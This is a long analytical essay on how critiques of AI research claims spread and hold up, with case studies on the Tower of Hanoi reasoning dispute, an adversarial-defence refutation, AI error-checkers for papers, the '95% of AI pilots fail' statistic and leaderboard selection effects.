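Lawsen's best-known objection was about the length of the answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Shojaee and colleagues had allowed up to 64,000 per answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write down. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical model that has a 99% chance of getting each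 move right, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens to list them | Share of the 64,000 limit | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | Almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | Almost zero |

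The objection holds for 13 disks or more. No model could have written out the 15-disk solution, which is five times as long as the output limit, so a score of zero there is meaningless. But most of the models failed before they reached nine disks, and the list of moves for eight disks would have taken up only 4% of the limit.

The first version of the reply had seemed to explain this. It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, so the length grew with the square of the number of moves. Seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, which puts the limit close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse came "well before these theoretical limits". According to Lawsen, a human who read the draft had suggested the mistaken assumption, and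 Claude's own version had used the simpler, correct one. Many commenters had assumed that any mistakes in the reply came from the AI.

Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early. The evidence is a replication by a user of X, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some of the failures, and it fits the finding that models wrote less as the puzzles grew. But this is a different claim from the original one, and it needs a count of how often models stopped early by choice, which the reply doesn't provide. Shojaee and colleagues had filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed some of the abbreviated ones.

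Small slips are another possible explanation. As the table's last column shows, a model that is right on 99% of moves would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones, with no change in how well it understands the rules. Real slips aren't independent, and a model that checked its work could catch some. Lawsen mentions a similar calculation but rejects it as proof of a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models can't adapt to their own weaknesses. The calculation does show that a sharp drop in accuracy is weak evidence that reasoning has sharply declined.

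The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for groups of more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that they had tested groups of six or more pairs, which cannot get across in a boat that size.

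The reason can be worked out by hand. While there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat has room for only one complete pair, and a complete pair has to bring it back, so these trips make no progress. The first trip that splits up the agents can carry at most three of them, which leaves *n* − 3 pairs on the starting bank, or *n* − 2 once a pair has brought the boat back. After that, the only way to make progress is for all the remaining agents to leave in one trip. The boat holds at most three people, so *n* − 2 can't be more than 3, and *n* can't be more than 5.

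Scoring models on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution was a clear mistake, and anyone could confirm it by hand. It invalidates the results for puzzles with six or more pairs. The smaller River Crossing puzzles all have solutions, and the objection doesn't affect the other three types of puzzle. Lawsen adds that models got zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were impossible, but quotes no answer in which a model did so.

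Lawsen also ran a new test, asking models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen describes these as the same models that Shojaee and colleagues had tested, but only one of the four named, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among them. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves, and because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, a model may well have memorized the program. Shojaee and colleagues had claimed that models fail at exact computation and don't benefit from explicit algorithms. A model that can write the program but gets the moves wrong would be consistent with that claim.

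The last objection was about how Shojaee and colleagues measured difficulty. They used the number of moves, but a Tower of Hanoi solution is long and each move is easy to work out. Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, has shorter solutions that can be much harder to find, especially since the instructions asked for the shortest one. This is a good reason not to compare scores between puzzles, but it matters less for the main finding that accuracy collapsed within each puzzle as the puzzle grew.

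Scoring Lawsen's reply as simply right or wrong would be misleading. It discredited part of the River Crossing results and gave good reasons to doubt that the limits were fundamental, but it didn't establish why most models failed before nine disks. Both papers are about models from the first half of 2025, so they provide little evidence about what current models can do.

### A refutation with a bug in it

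Critics who run experiments can make experimental errors too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang from the one behind the MIT preprint) examined a method for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a program to misidentify them. A common rule lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A defence's "robust accuracy" is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack.

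Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported high robust accuracy for their defence, which adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions from different layers of the network. When the critics ran the released code against a standard set of attacks, they got similar results, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. But they objected that these attacks were too weak.

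Most attacks calculate which small changes to an image would increase the model's error, then make those changes step by step. The defence's randomness made this calculation unreliable, so the attacks could miss adversarial examples. The critics confirmed this by altering the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. The critics then built a stronger attack, which averaged the calculation over many random runs and worked out the changes on a simplified copy of the model before applying them to the real one. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

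These figures correct an error in the first version of the refutation. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up and some images were altered by ten times the permitted amount. An attack that can change images that much will beat almost any defence, so the published results were wrong. Fort, whose work the refutation criticised, found the bug. The critics fixed it, revised their claims and thanked him. They also combined their results with those of a second team that had been testing the same defence separately.

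The main conclusion still held, because even the corrected attack left the defence with a fraction of the robustness it had shown in the standard test. A reader who dismissed the refutation when the bug came to light, or who quoted its original numbers, would have been wrong about the defence. For the revised version, the critics saved every altered image to disk and wrote a separate program to check the images against the original data and the original defence. This check makes the same error much less likely to recur, and other critics could easily copy it.

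The field's history should also affect how much readers initially believe a critique like this. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers later broke almost all defences of this type. If 90% of such claims are faulty, a reader would be right to suspect the defence before anyone attacked it, and a critique only as informative as the tweets in Zheng and colleagues' sample would raise the chance of a fault to 98%. The estimate of how informative those tweets are comes from other sciences, and a worked-out attack is presumably stronger evidence than a tweet.

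### AI systems as critics

Language models can now read far more papers than human critics can, so researchers have started to measure how accurate the models' criticisms are. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and ignored matters of judgment such as novelty or writing quality. One model listed possible mistakes, then a second removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

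The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, more than half of them in the mathematics. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could have caused some of this increase, but the researchers still found a rise when they checked only the first ten pages.

The researchers read through 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed that 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. That is a good record for a critic, but the researchers had also built the checker, and all 316 came from 60 papers in which it had already flagged something substantive. It may do worse on cleaner papers. The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them, which is its recall. If both rates held everywhere, the average paper would contain between six and seven objective mistakes.

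Most of these mistakes are minor. The checker flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers, so a reader learns almost nothing about a paper from hearing that an AI found a mistake in it. By the logic of the tweet calculation, a critic who complains about everyone doesn't help readers tell good papers from bad ones, even if every complaint is accurate. The substantive label is more useful, since it applied to at least one mistake in only about 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

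Bianchi and colleagues counted a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that isn't obvious, so a paper can contain a substantive mistake and still reach the right conclusions. One paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The human reviewer agreed with the AI checker that this mistake was real and substantive, but a wrong dataset size in the text need not change the paper's results. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker had labelled 76 as substantive and the human reviewers 86, and they agreed on 62.

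Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *FLAWS*. They took papers accepted at ICML in 2025 and had language models insert an error that would invalidate one of each paper's main claims. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 altered papers. Each model under test then had to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error, in order of suspicion. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, with 19.8% for its top ten.

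This is well below the 60% in *To Err Is Human*, although both results came from GPT-5. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Bianchi and colleagues planted some errors that needed little expertise to spot, such as miscalculations and incorrect citations, while Xi and colleagues wanted errors that damaged the argument. Those errors matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a claim, and they seem harder for models to find.

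A human still has to read the passages that a model picks out. Someone checking GPT-5's top ten would read about 26 passages for each planted error found. Reading only the top three would reduce this to about 16, but would miss four out of five planted errors. Some of the other passages might contain genuine mistakes that were already in the paper. OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since these tests, so both sets of figures probably understate what AI critics can find now.

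## How far does a correction travel compared with the claim?

A critic who finds a real error still has to inform the people who believed the claim. Correction reach is the share of the claim's readers who later see the correction. If 100,000 people read that a model has passed an exam, and 5,000 of them later read that the exam was flawed, the reach is 5%. It stays at 5% even if another 50,000 people read only the criticism.

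The main studies of how far corrections travel count posts, news stories and citations, though a direct measurement would require following the same readers for months. These studies cover retracted papers from science as a whole, and their numbers apply only loosely to AI, partly because journals take about two and a half years on average to retract a paper, while a rapid critique appears within weeks.

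### Attention before and after a retraction

In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) compared early attention to 2,830 retracted papers and 13,599 controls, using records from Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research. They matched each retracted paper with controls from the same journal that had a similar publication date, number of authors and citation record. In the six months after publication, before any retraction, the retracted papers drew more mentions on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference sources such as Wikipedia. On Twitter (now X), they still drew more mentions after the researchers excluded critical tweets. A few heavily covered papers probably account for much of the gap in news mentions, since a test that compared typical papers found no difference there.

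By the time of the retraction, most of this attention had gone. In the two months before it, 80.2% of the retracted papers had no mentions, and in the final month 93.6% had none. Mentions rose again afterwards, mainly because people were discussing the retraction. With those posts removed, the retracted papers drew no more attention than the controls, and their mentions fell no faster than before.

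Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention to faulty papers. That seems right, since a journal can't reduce attention that has already faded. But news of the retractions did spread in a burst of posts, though the data can't show whether it reached the people who had seen the original paper. Most papers also get few mentions to begin with, so two quiet months are normal for a paper of that age.

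The timing results are more encouraging for rapid critiques. When a journal took more than seven months to retract a paper, a very small share of the paper's mentions came in the final month before retraction. A critic who posts in the first week can reach readers while they are still talking about the claim.

The group that counted critical tweets before retraction also ran a larger study of attention, *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 15,461 papers published from 2012 to 2021 and later retracted individually, not in bulk. More than half had no recorded mentions at any time. The table gives the totals for the rest. The post-retraction figures include mentions of the retraction notice as well as of the paper.

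| Where | Mentions before retraction | Mentions after retraction | After, as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10,671 | 4,971 | 47% |
| Blogs | 2,674 | 3,914 | 146% |
| X | 288,357 | 115,725 | 40% |

Blogs are the exception, presumably because some, such as Retraction Watch, specialize in retractions. These percentages count posts, not readers, and some of the later posts share the paper without mentioning the retraction, so the percentages don't measure how far corrections travel.

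Zheng and colleagues then asked whether attention speeds up retraction. For each type of outlet, they compared the most-mentioned 30% of the papers it had covered with similar papers that had no mentions. Journals retracted papers sooner when those papers had drawn heavy attention in the news or on X. For blogs, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Public pressure could explain why journals retracted heavily covered papers faster, but so could the type of fault. Mistakes were a reason for retraction in 60.9% of the papers with heavy news coverage and 32.0% of those with none. Journals took an average of 783 days to retract papers for mistakes and 1,142 days for falsification or manipulation, which need longer investigations. The researchers didn't match papers on the reason for retraction, so publicity may not account for all of the difference in speed.

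Heavy news coverage after a retraction was associated with more citations, though the group was small, with 144 papers that had at least four news mentions. The researchers' model implies that these papers' annual citations, compared with their earlier level, rose about 1.9 times as much as those of unmentioned papers (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). They found no significant effect for blogs or X.

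Some of the additional citations may warn readers about the paper, since the news had covered the retraction notice for 79% of these papers. Others may come from researchers who heard of the paper through the coverage and never learned of the retraction. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate critical citations from approving ones. In the sample of 400 retracted papers described earlier, researchers checked a few late citations, and none mentioned the retraction. This makes it less likely that the additional citations are warnings, but those 400 papers weren't selected for news coverage.

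*Retracted Articles about COVID-19 Vaccines Enable Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (Abhari, Villa-Turek and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,876 English-language tweets posted about nine papers after their retraction. Of the 1,114 original tweets, 587 (52.7%) were misleading. Most of these shared the paper as if it were still valid, and the rest called the retraction politically motivated.

Other users mostly retweeted the accurate tweets. The misleading ones received 749 retweets, about 1.3 each, while the other 527 received 3,013, or 5.7 each. But the accurate tweets circulated mainly within one large group of users, and several smaller groups shared mostly misinformation. An average can therefore overstate a correction's reach, because the people who most need it may be in a group that never sees it.

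The accurate tweets also came late. One of the studies reported heart inflammation in about 1 in 1,000 vaccinations. It counted 32,000 doses when the true number was about 800,000, so the rate was 25 times too high. By the time of its retraction, the study had over 7,000 mentions on Twitter, more than the sample's tweets about all nine papers combined.

Abhari and colleagues suggest that platforms could automatically label posts that link to retracted papers. Zotero, a program researchers use to manage references, already warns users who save a retracted paper. Labels show the correction to everyone who sees the post after they are added, but not to people who saw it earlier. Such labels depend on an official list of retractions, which hardly exists for AI preprints and doesn't exist for company announcements. Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to posts, doesn't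 need such a list. None of the studies described here measured its effect or looked at posts about AI.

### Reaching people and persuading them

People who see a correction may not believe it. Suppose that a false claim shifts everyone's beliefs by the same amount, and that a correction reaches a share *r* of them and removes a share *f* of the shift in those it reaches. The share of the original effect that remains is

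1 − *r* × *f*

When few of the people who saw a claim also see its correction, making the correction more persuasive makes little difference. If the correction reaches 20% of them and halves the claim's effect on each, 90% of the total effect remains. Even if it removed the effect completely for everyone it reached, 80% would remain.

In persuasion experiments, psychologists show the correction to everyone in the relevant group. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of many such experiments on false claims about science, covering topics such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) gives their pooled result as *d* = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), where *d* is the difference between two groups'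 averages in standard deviations. Several other papers that cite the meta-analysis give 0.19, which is also not significantly different from zero.

Butler and colleagues objected that the result combined two different effects. The correction effect measures how much a correction helped, by comparing people who saw only the false claim with people who saw the claim and then a correction. The persistence effect measures how much of the damage remains, by comparing the corrected group with people who never saw the false claim. Chan and Albarracín had reversed the sign of the persistence effect and averaged it with the correction effect.

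An invented example shows what this does. Three groups rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. People who never saw the claim average 4, people who saw it average 6, and people who saw it and then a correction average 5. The correction effect is (6 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the persistence effect is (5 − 4) ÷ 2 = 0.5. With the second sign reversed, the average is zero, although the correction removed half of the damage. With *c* for the correction effect and *p* for the persistence effect, and equal weight on each, the pooled figure is

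(*c* − *p*) ÷ 2

This measure is positive only when a correction removes more than half of the false claim's effect, so a result near zero can occur even when corrections work fairly well.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooled figure but also reported a separate correction effect of *d* = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50). If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average corrected person believes the misinformation less strongly than about 65% of the uncorrected group. They said they had never claimed that corrections had no effect, and that they had reported the separate figure in the original paper. They used "debunking" to mean removing a false belief, not merely weakening it.

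They combined the effects for two practical reasons. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, so using just one would have meant discarding data. The published correction effects also looked skewed, with too few studies finding little or no benefit, perhaps because researchers hadn't published those results. The persistence effects looked skewed the other way, so combining the two made the results more symmetrical. If studies of ineffective corrections are missing from the literature, the true correction effect is probably smaller than 0.39.

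In October 2025, Butler and colleagues debated Chan and Albarracin over the latter's 2023 meta-analysis of corrections to false beliefs about science. Both teams agree that corrections reduce these beliefs without eliminating them. Butler and colleagues have the better case on how to report this, since most readers who see corrections described as "not successful" will conclude that they don't work. Butler's team found that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis used it to claim that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin reread the same 52 and counted six.

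Applying these results to AI is a guess. Some of the papers in that dispute describe politically divided topics as especially hard to correct, and a benchmark score is less divisive than a vaccine, so a claim about a score may be easier to correct. But a reader may need technical knowledge to follow a correction about leaked test data.

### Critiques that few papers cite

In machine learning, the evidence on how far corrections travel consists of individual cases, mostly ones that Schaeffer and colleagues collected to argue for a refutation track. Their clearest figure compares citations of two 2019 papers on adversarial examples, the subtly altered images that fool classifiers. The well-known *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argued that these images exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a critique in the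 online journal Distill, argued that some exploit no such pattern. The critique has about 2% as many citations as the original.

The gap is large but doesn't mean 98% of readers missed the critique. Many papers cite a famous result only as background, and their authors would have no reason to cite a specific objection. The critique also limited the original claim more than it overturned it. Almost any response to a very popular paper will have far fewer citations than the paper itself. A better measure would be what share of the later papers that rely on the disputed conclusion also cite the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report that share.

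Other corrections have no citation count because nobody published them as papers. In 2024 researchers proposed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and reported that it beat the standard one. Another researcher, Jordan, found that they had not tuned the standard optimizer properly, which made it a weak baseline. Jordan posted the finding on Twitter but never published a paper about it, saying that the field would not value one. People who find the original paper through a search or a reference list have no easy way to learn of the problem.

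Doubts about Doc2Vec, the much-cited document method described earlier, took years to reach the literature. The online comments that Schaeffer and colleagues cite go back to 2014, the year the paper appeared, and the second author's public statement dates from 2015. Raff and Farris described this history in a 2023 paper. During those years the criticism was public, but readers had to know it existed to find it.

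### The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

The best-known recent example in AI is a statistic about corporate pilot programs. In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group connected with the MIT Media Lab, released *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. On 18 August Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that about 5% of AI pilot programs achieve rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stall. Within days, other outlets were reporting that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail.

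Wiblin (2026), podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, traced the 95% figure to a chart about custom AI tools, built or bought for a specific task. Of the organizations surveyed, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was 25% (5 ÷ 20).

The report's definition of success was also strict and inconsistent. Its methods appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators. According to Wiblin, a project also needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and the report doesn't define either word. The report measured returns six months after the pilot, and the headlines left out its caveat that this might be too soon and might understate success.

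Wiblin's 25% is an improvement on the headline figure, but it is also uncertain. Wiblin infers that the chart is based on the 52 interviews, in which case 5% is two or three organizations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all organizations that succeeded runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten would have run a pilot, and with three successes among those ten, the interval for the pilot success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but these organizations had volunteered to talk about AI.

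Other critics questioned whether the report supports any such figure. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, objected that it barely explains how the 95% was calculated. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* points out that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, but the report never gives the answers. The report itself calls some of its figures "directionally accurate", a vague description for a claim as specific as 95% of organizations getting nothing.

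The critics also made mistakes, or at least contradicted each other. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, writes that the figure isn't in the report, while Wiblin and BigDATAwire say that the report does describe a 95% failure rate. They disagree partly because of wording, since Zava was looking for a statement about 95% of pilots and found one about 95% of organizations. According to Wiblin's transcript, staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools, but the written summary gives the figure as over 90% of the staff, which is the same kind of error Wiblin was correcting.

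Criticism of the headline came quickly. On 21 August, three days after Estrada's story, Fortune (2025) ran an essay warning that investors had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite its conclusion. Technology stocks had already fallen, though the essay attributes this partly to investors' reading of remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) appeared the same month. On 26 August, Bordoloi (2025) argued in *95% Companies Failing with AI* that nearly everyone had misread the report.

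Many people who wanted to check the claim couldn't get the report. In *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines Everyone is Talking About*, Sanders describes requesting a copy through a Google form and getting no reply. Days after the story went viral, academics were still asking on X where to find a copy. The most detailed of these critiques, 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), came out on 28 April, eight months after the headlines. Wiblin had recorded it in February.

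The 95 percent figure stayed in use through 2026, though its meaning varied. *From pilot mania to portfolio discipline* (Ferrazzi, Smith and Roberts, 2026) repeated it in March in Fortune, which had published the cautionary essay seven months earlier. *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered…* (James, 2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали* (Darth Sahara, 2026) repeated it in July. *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) used it again on 2 November, more than 14 months after Estrada's story and six months after Wiblin's critique.

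| Source | 95% of what? | What did they lack? |
|---|---|---|
| The report's chart | Organizations, most of which had run no pilot | A custom AI tool in production |
| The report's executive summary | Organizations | A measurable return |
| Estrada, August 2025 | Pilot programs | Rapid revenue growth |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues, March 2026 | Pilots | Measurable business value at any time |
| James, July 2026 | Pilots | A measurable return |
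| Darth Sahara, July 2026 | Companies | A return |
| Blake, November 2026 | Pilots | A measurable effect on profit and loss |

This variation makes the claim harder to correct. Wiblin's arithmetic refutes the versions about pilots, but someone who says that 95% of companies saw no return can point to the same statement in the report. Refuting that version takes a different argument about the unexplained calculation and the missing interview answers. The March 2026 version also drops the time limit, so a result measured after six months becomes a claim that pilots never deliver.

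These examples show that people kept using the figure after critics objected to it, but not how far the criticism spread. Someone could estimate that by sampling articles that used the figure after August 2025 and counting how many mentioned the objections. Even an accurate figure would have been out of date by November 2026 because, as Wiblin notes, the pilots ran on AI models from 2024.

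## Why do overstated claims keep appearing?

People who repeated the 95% figure faced few consequences, even after critics had explained its flaws. Researchers and AI companies are in a similar position. A claim gets much of its attention in the first few days, before outsiders have had time to check it, and the consequences of being wrong come later, if at all. Critics' own reasons for speaking up or staying quiet also affect which errors become public.

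### Authors: attention and citations

A researcher's career depends partly on how often other papers cite their work. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) measured how citations relate to attention on X. They studied two accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that share other people's new preprints with large audiences. The accounts shared half of the papers within 24 hours of their release on arXiv, and 95% within a week.

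The study covers more than 8,000 papers shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The researchers paired most of them with a control paper from the same year and conference or journal. The papers in each pair also had similar numbers of authors, similar author citation records, and similar topics, as judged by a program that compared titles and abstracts.

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are therefore 1.7 and 2.6, but the abstract describes them as two to three times as many citations. The lower ratio is for AK's papers, which are by far the larger group.

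The matching makes it unlikely that the shared papers did better just because they were older, came from more prestigious conferences or had better-known authors. But AK and Komatsuzaki presumably choose papers they expect people to like, and a paper with an impressive demonstration might have been cited as often if they hadn't shared it. To check for differences in quality, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores, which they could find for 939 of 7,222 pairs, and saw no significant difference. This doesn't rule out a difference in quality, since review scores are noisy and reviewers aren't trying to predict how many people will use a paper.

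The researchers also used the scores to adjust their estimate:

effect = (share highly cited − share highly scored, among shared papers) − (the same difference among controls)

Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced these effects but didn't remove them. The adjustment works only if whatever makes a paper appealing raises its citations and its review scores equally. An exciting demonstration probably raises citations more than review scores, in which case part of the adjusted effect still comes from the paper's own appeal rather than from the influencers.

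A randomized experiment avoids this problem because chance decides which papers get shared. Branch et al. (2024), who are popular science communicators in the life sciences, repeatedly took five papers from the same journal and month and tweeted one at random. Immediately after the tweets, people downloaded the tweeted papers about three times as often as the others. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, and neither difference was statistically significant. If tweets had an effect close to what the AI medians suggest, this experiment would probably have detected it. AI researchers may respond more to X than biologists do, but the result is a good reason to suspect that much of the gap in AI comes from which papers the influencers choose.

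Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) studied over half a million papers in computer science and physics and estimated how many extra citations each practice brings in the first five years.

| Practice | Computer science conference papers | Physics journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Posting early on arXiv | 21.1 ± 17.4 | 3.9 ± 1.1 |
| Revising the arXiv version | 18.4 ± 17.6 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |
| Promotion on X | 44.4 ± 8 | 6.9 ± 3.5 |

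The estimate for early posting in computer science is very imprecise, ranging from about 4 to about 39 additional citations. The estimate for promotion on X is more precise, but people may still be promoting their strongest papers. The 44 additional citations are also an average, which a few very popular papers can raise. In Weissburg and colleagues' study, the medians differed by only 10 and 19.

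None of these studies measured whether the papers that spread were exaggerated, so the following explanation is an inference. Bold claims are probably easier to share than careful ones, and an influencer who shares a paper on its first day can't know whether it will survive criticism.

Another source of overstatement is better supported by evidence and doesn't require any dishonesty. Researchers who propose a new method decide how much effort to put into the old one they compare it with. The less they improve the old method relative to the new one, the larger the gain they report.

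*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for training language models, with ten alternatives. Published papers had claimed that several of the alternatives were twice as fast as AdamW, meaning that they needed half as much training text to reach the same result. But many of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues changed just one of those settings, the learning rate, AdamW itself became up to twice as fast on a small model.

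A paper could therefore truthfully report a twofold speedup over AdamW for an optimizer that had no advantage over a properly tuned version.

After tuning every optimizer, Wen and colleagues found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, the speedup was only about 1.1 times. Several papers had shared the same weak baseline, so their results would have looked like independent evidence that AdamW was easy to beat.

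### Companies: the best of 27

AI companies compete for first place on public leaderboards. One of the most prominent is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users type a request, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one before seeing the models' names. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. In November 2024, a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and a newer Google model replaced that one the next day.

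*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few companies had an unfair advantage because they could test unreleased models on the site under code names. Between January and March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the one for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A company could see each variant's score, release the one it preferred and never publish the other scores.

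Both sides of this dispute had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper says that their experience submitting those models prompted the study. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

Choosing the best score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and its standard error is roughly how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. If a company tests *N* equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high by

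*c*(*N*) × standard error

where *c*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The highest of 27 scores is therefore about two standard errors too high.

To convert this into leaderboard points, we assume that a model wins about half its votes against opponents whose scores are already well known. The standard error of its score after *n* votes is then about 347 ÷ √*n* points on a chess-style scale. The table gives the average inflation in points.

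| Equally good variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Thirteen points is a tiny difference in quality, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

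Arena's operators replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but the selection effect comes from such noise. A company that got both scores and published only the 1069 would have gained four places by luck.

The operators had a stronger objection to the paper's estimate of how much private testing can raise a score. They said its figure of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Their own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

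The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, distinguishes between choosing a lucky score and choosing a model that is really better. Variants differ in quality, so a company that tests many of them can gain in both ways. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each estimate has a standard error of 11. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average score about 46 points above the typical one, because 2.00 × √(20² + 11²) ≈ 46. Luck accounts for 11² ÷ (20² + 11²), or 23%, of this gap, which is about 11 points. The other 35 points are a real improvement in how much voters like the model.

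Arena's operators consider the real improvement a benefit, since benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best models. That is reasonable for the company's customers if they need what Arena's voters prefer. But a rival that tests only one variant may rank lower without being worse at building models.

Meta's Llama 4 release is an example of a company adapting a model to the voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed that it was the model they could download. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized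 to appeal to human voters. This doesn't prove that Meta published the highest of its 27 scores, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private results.

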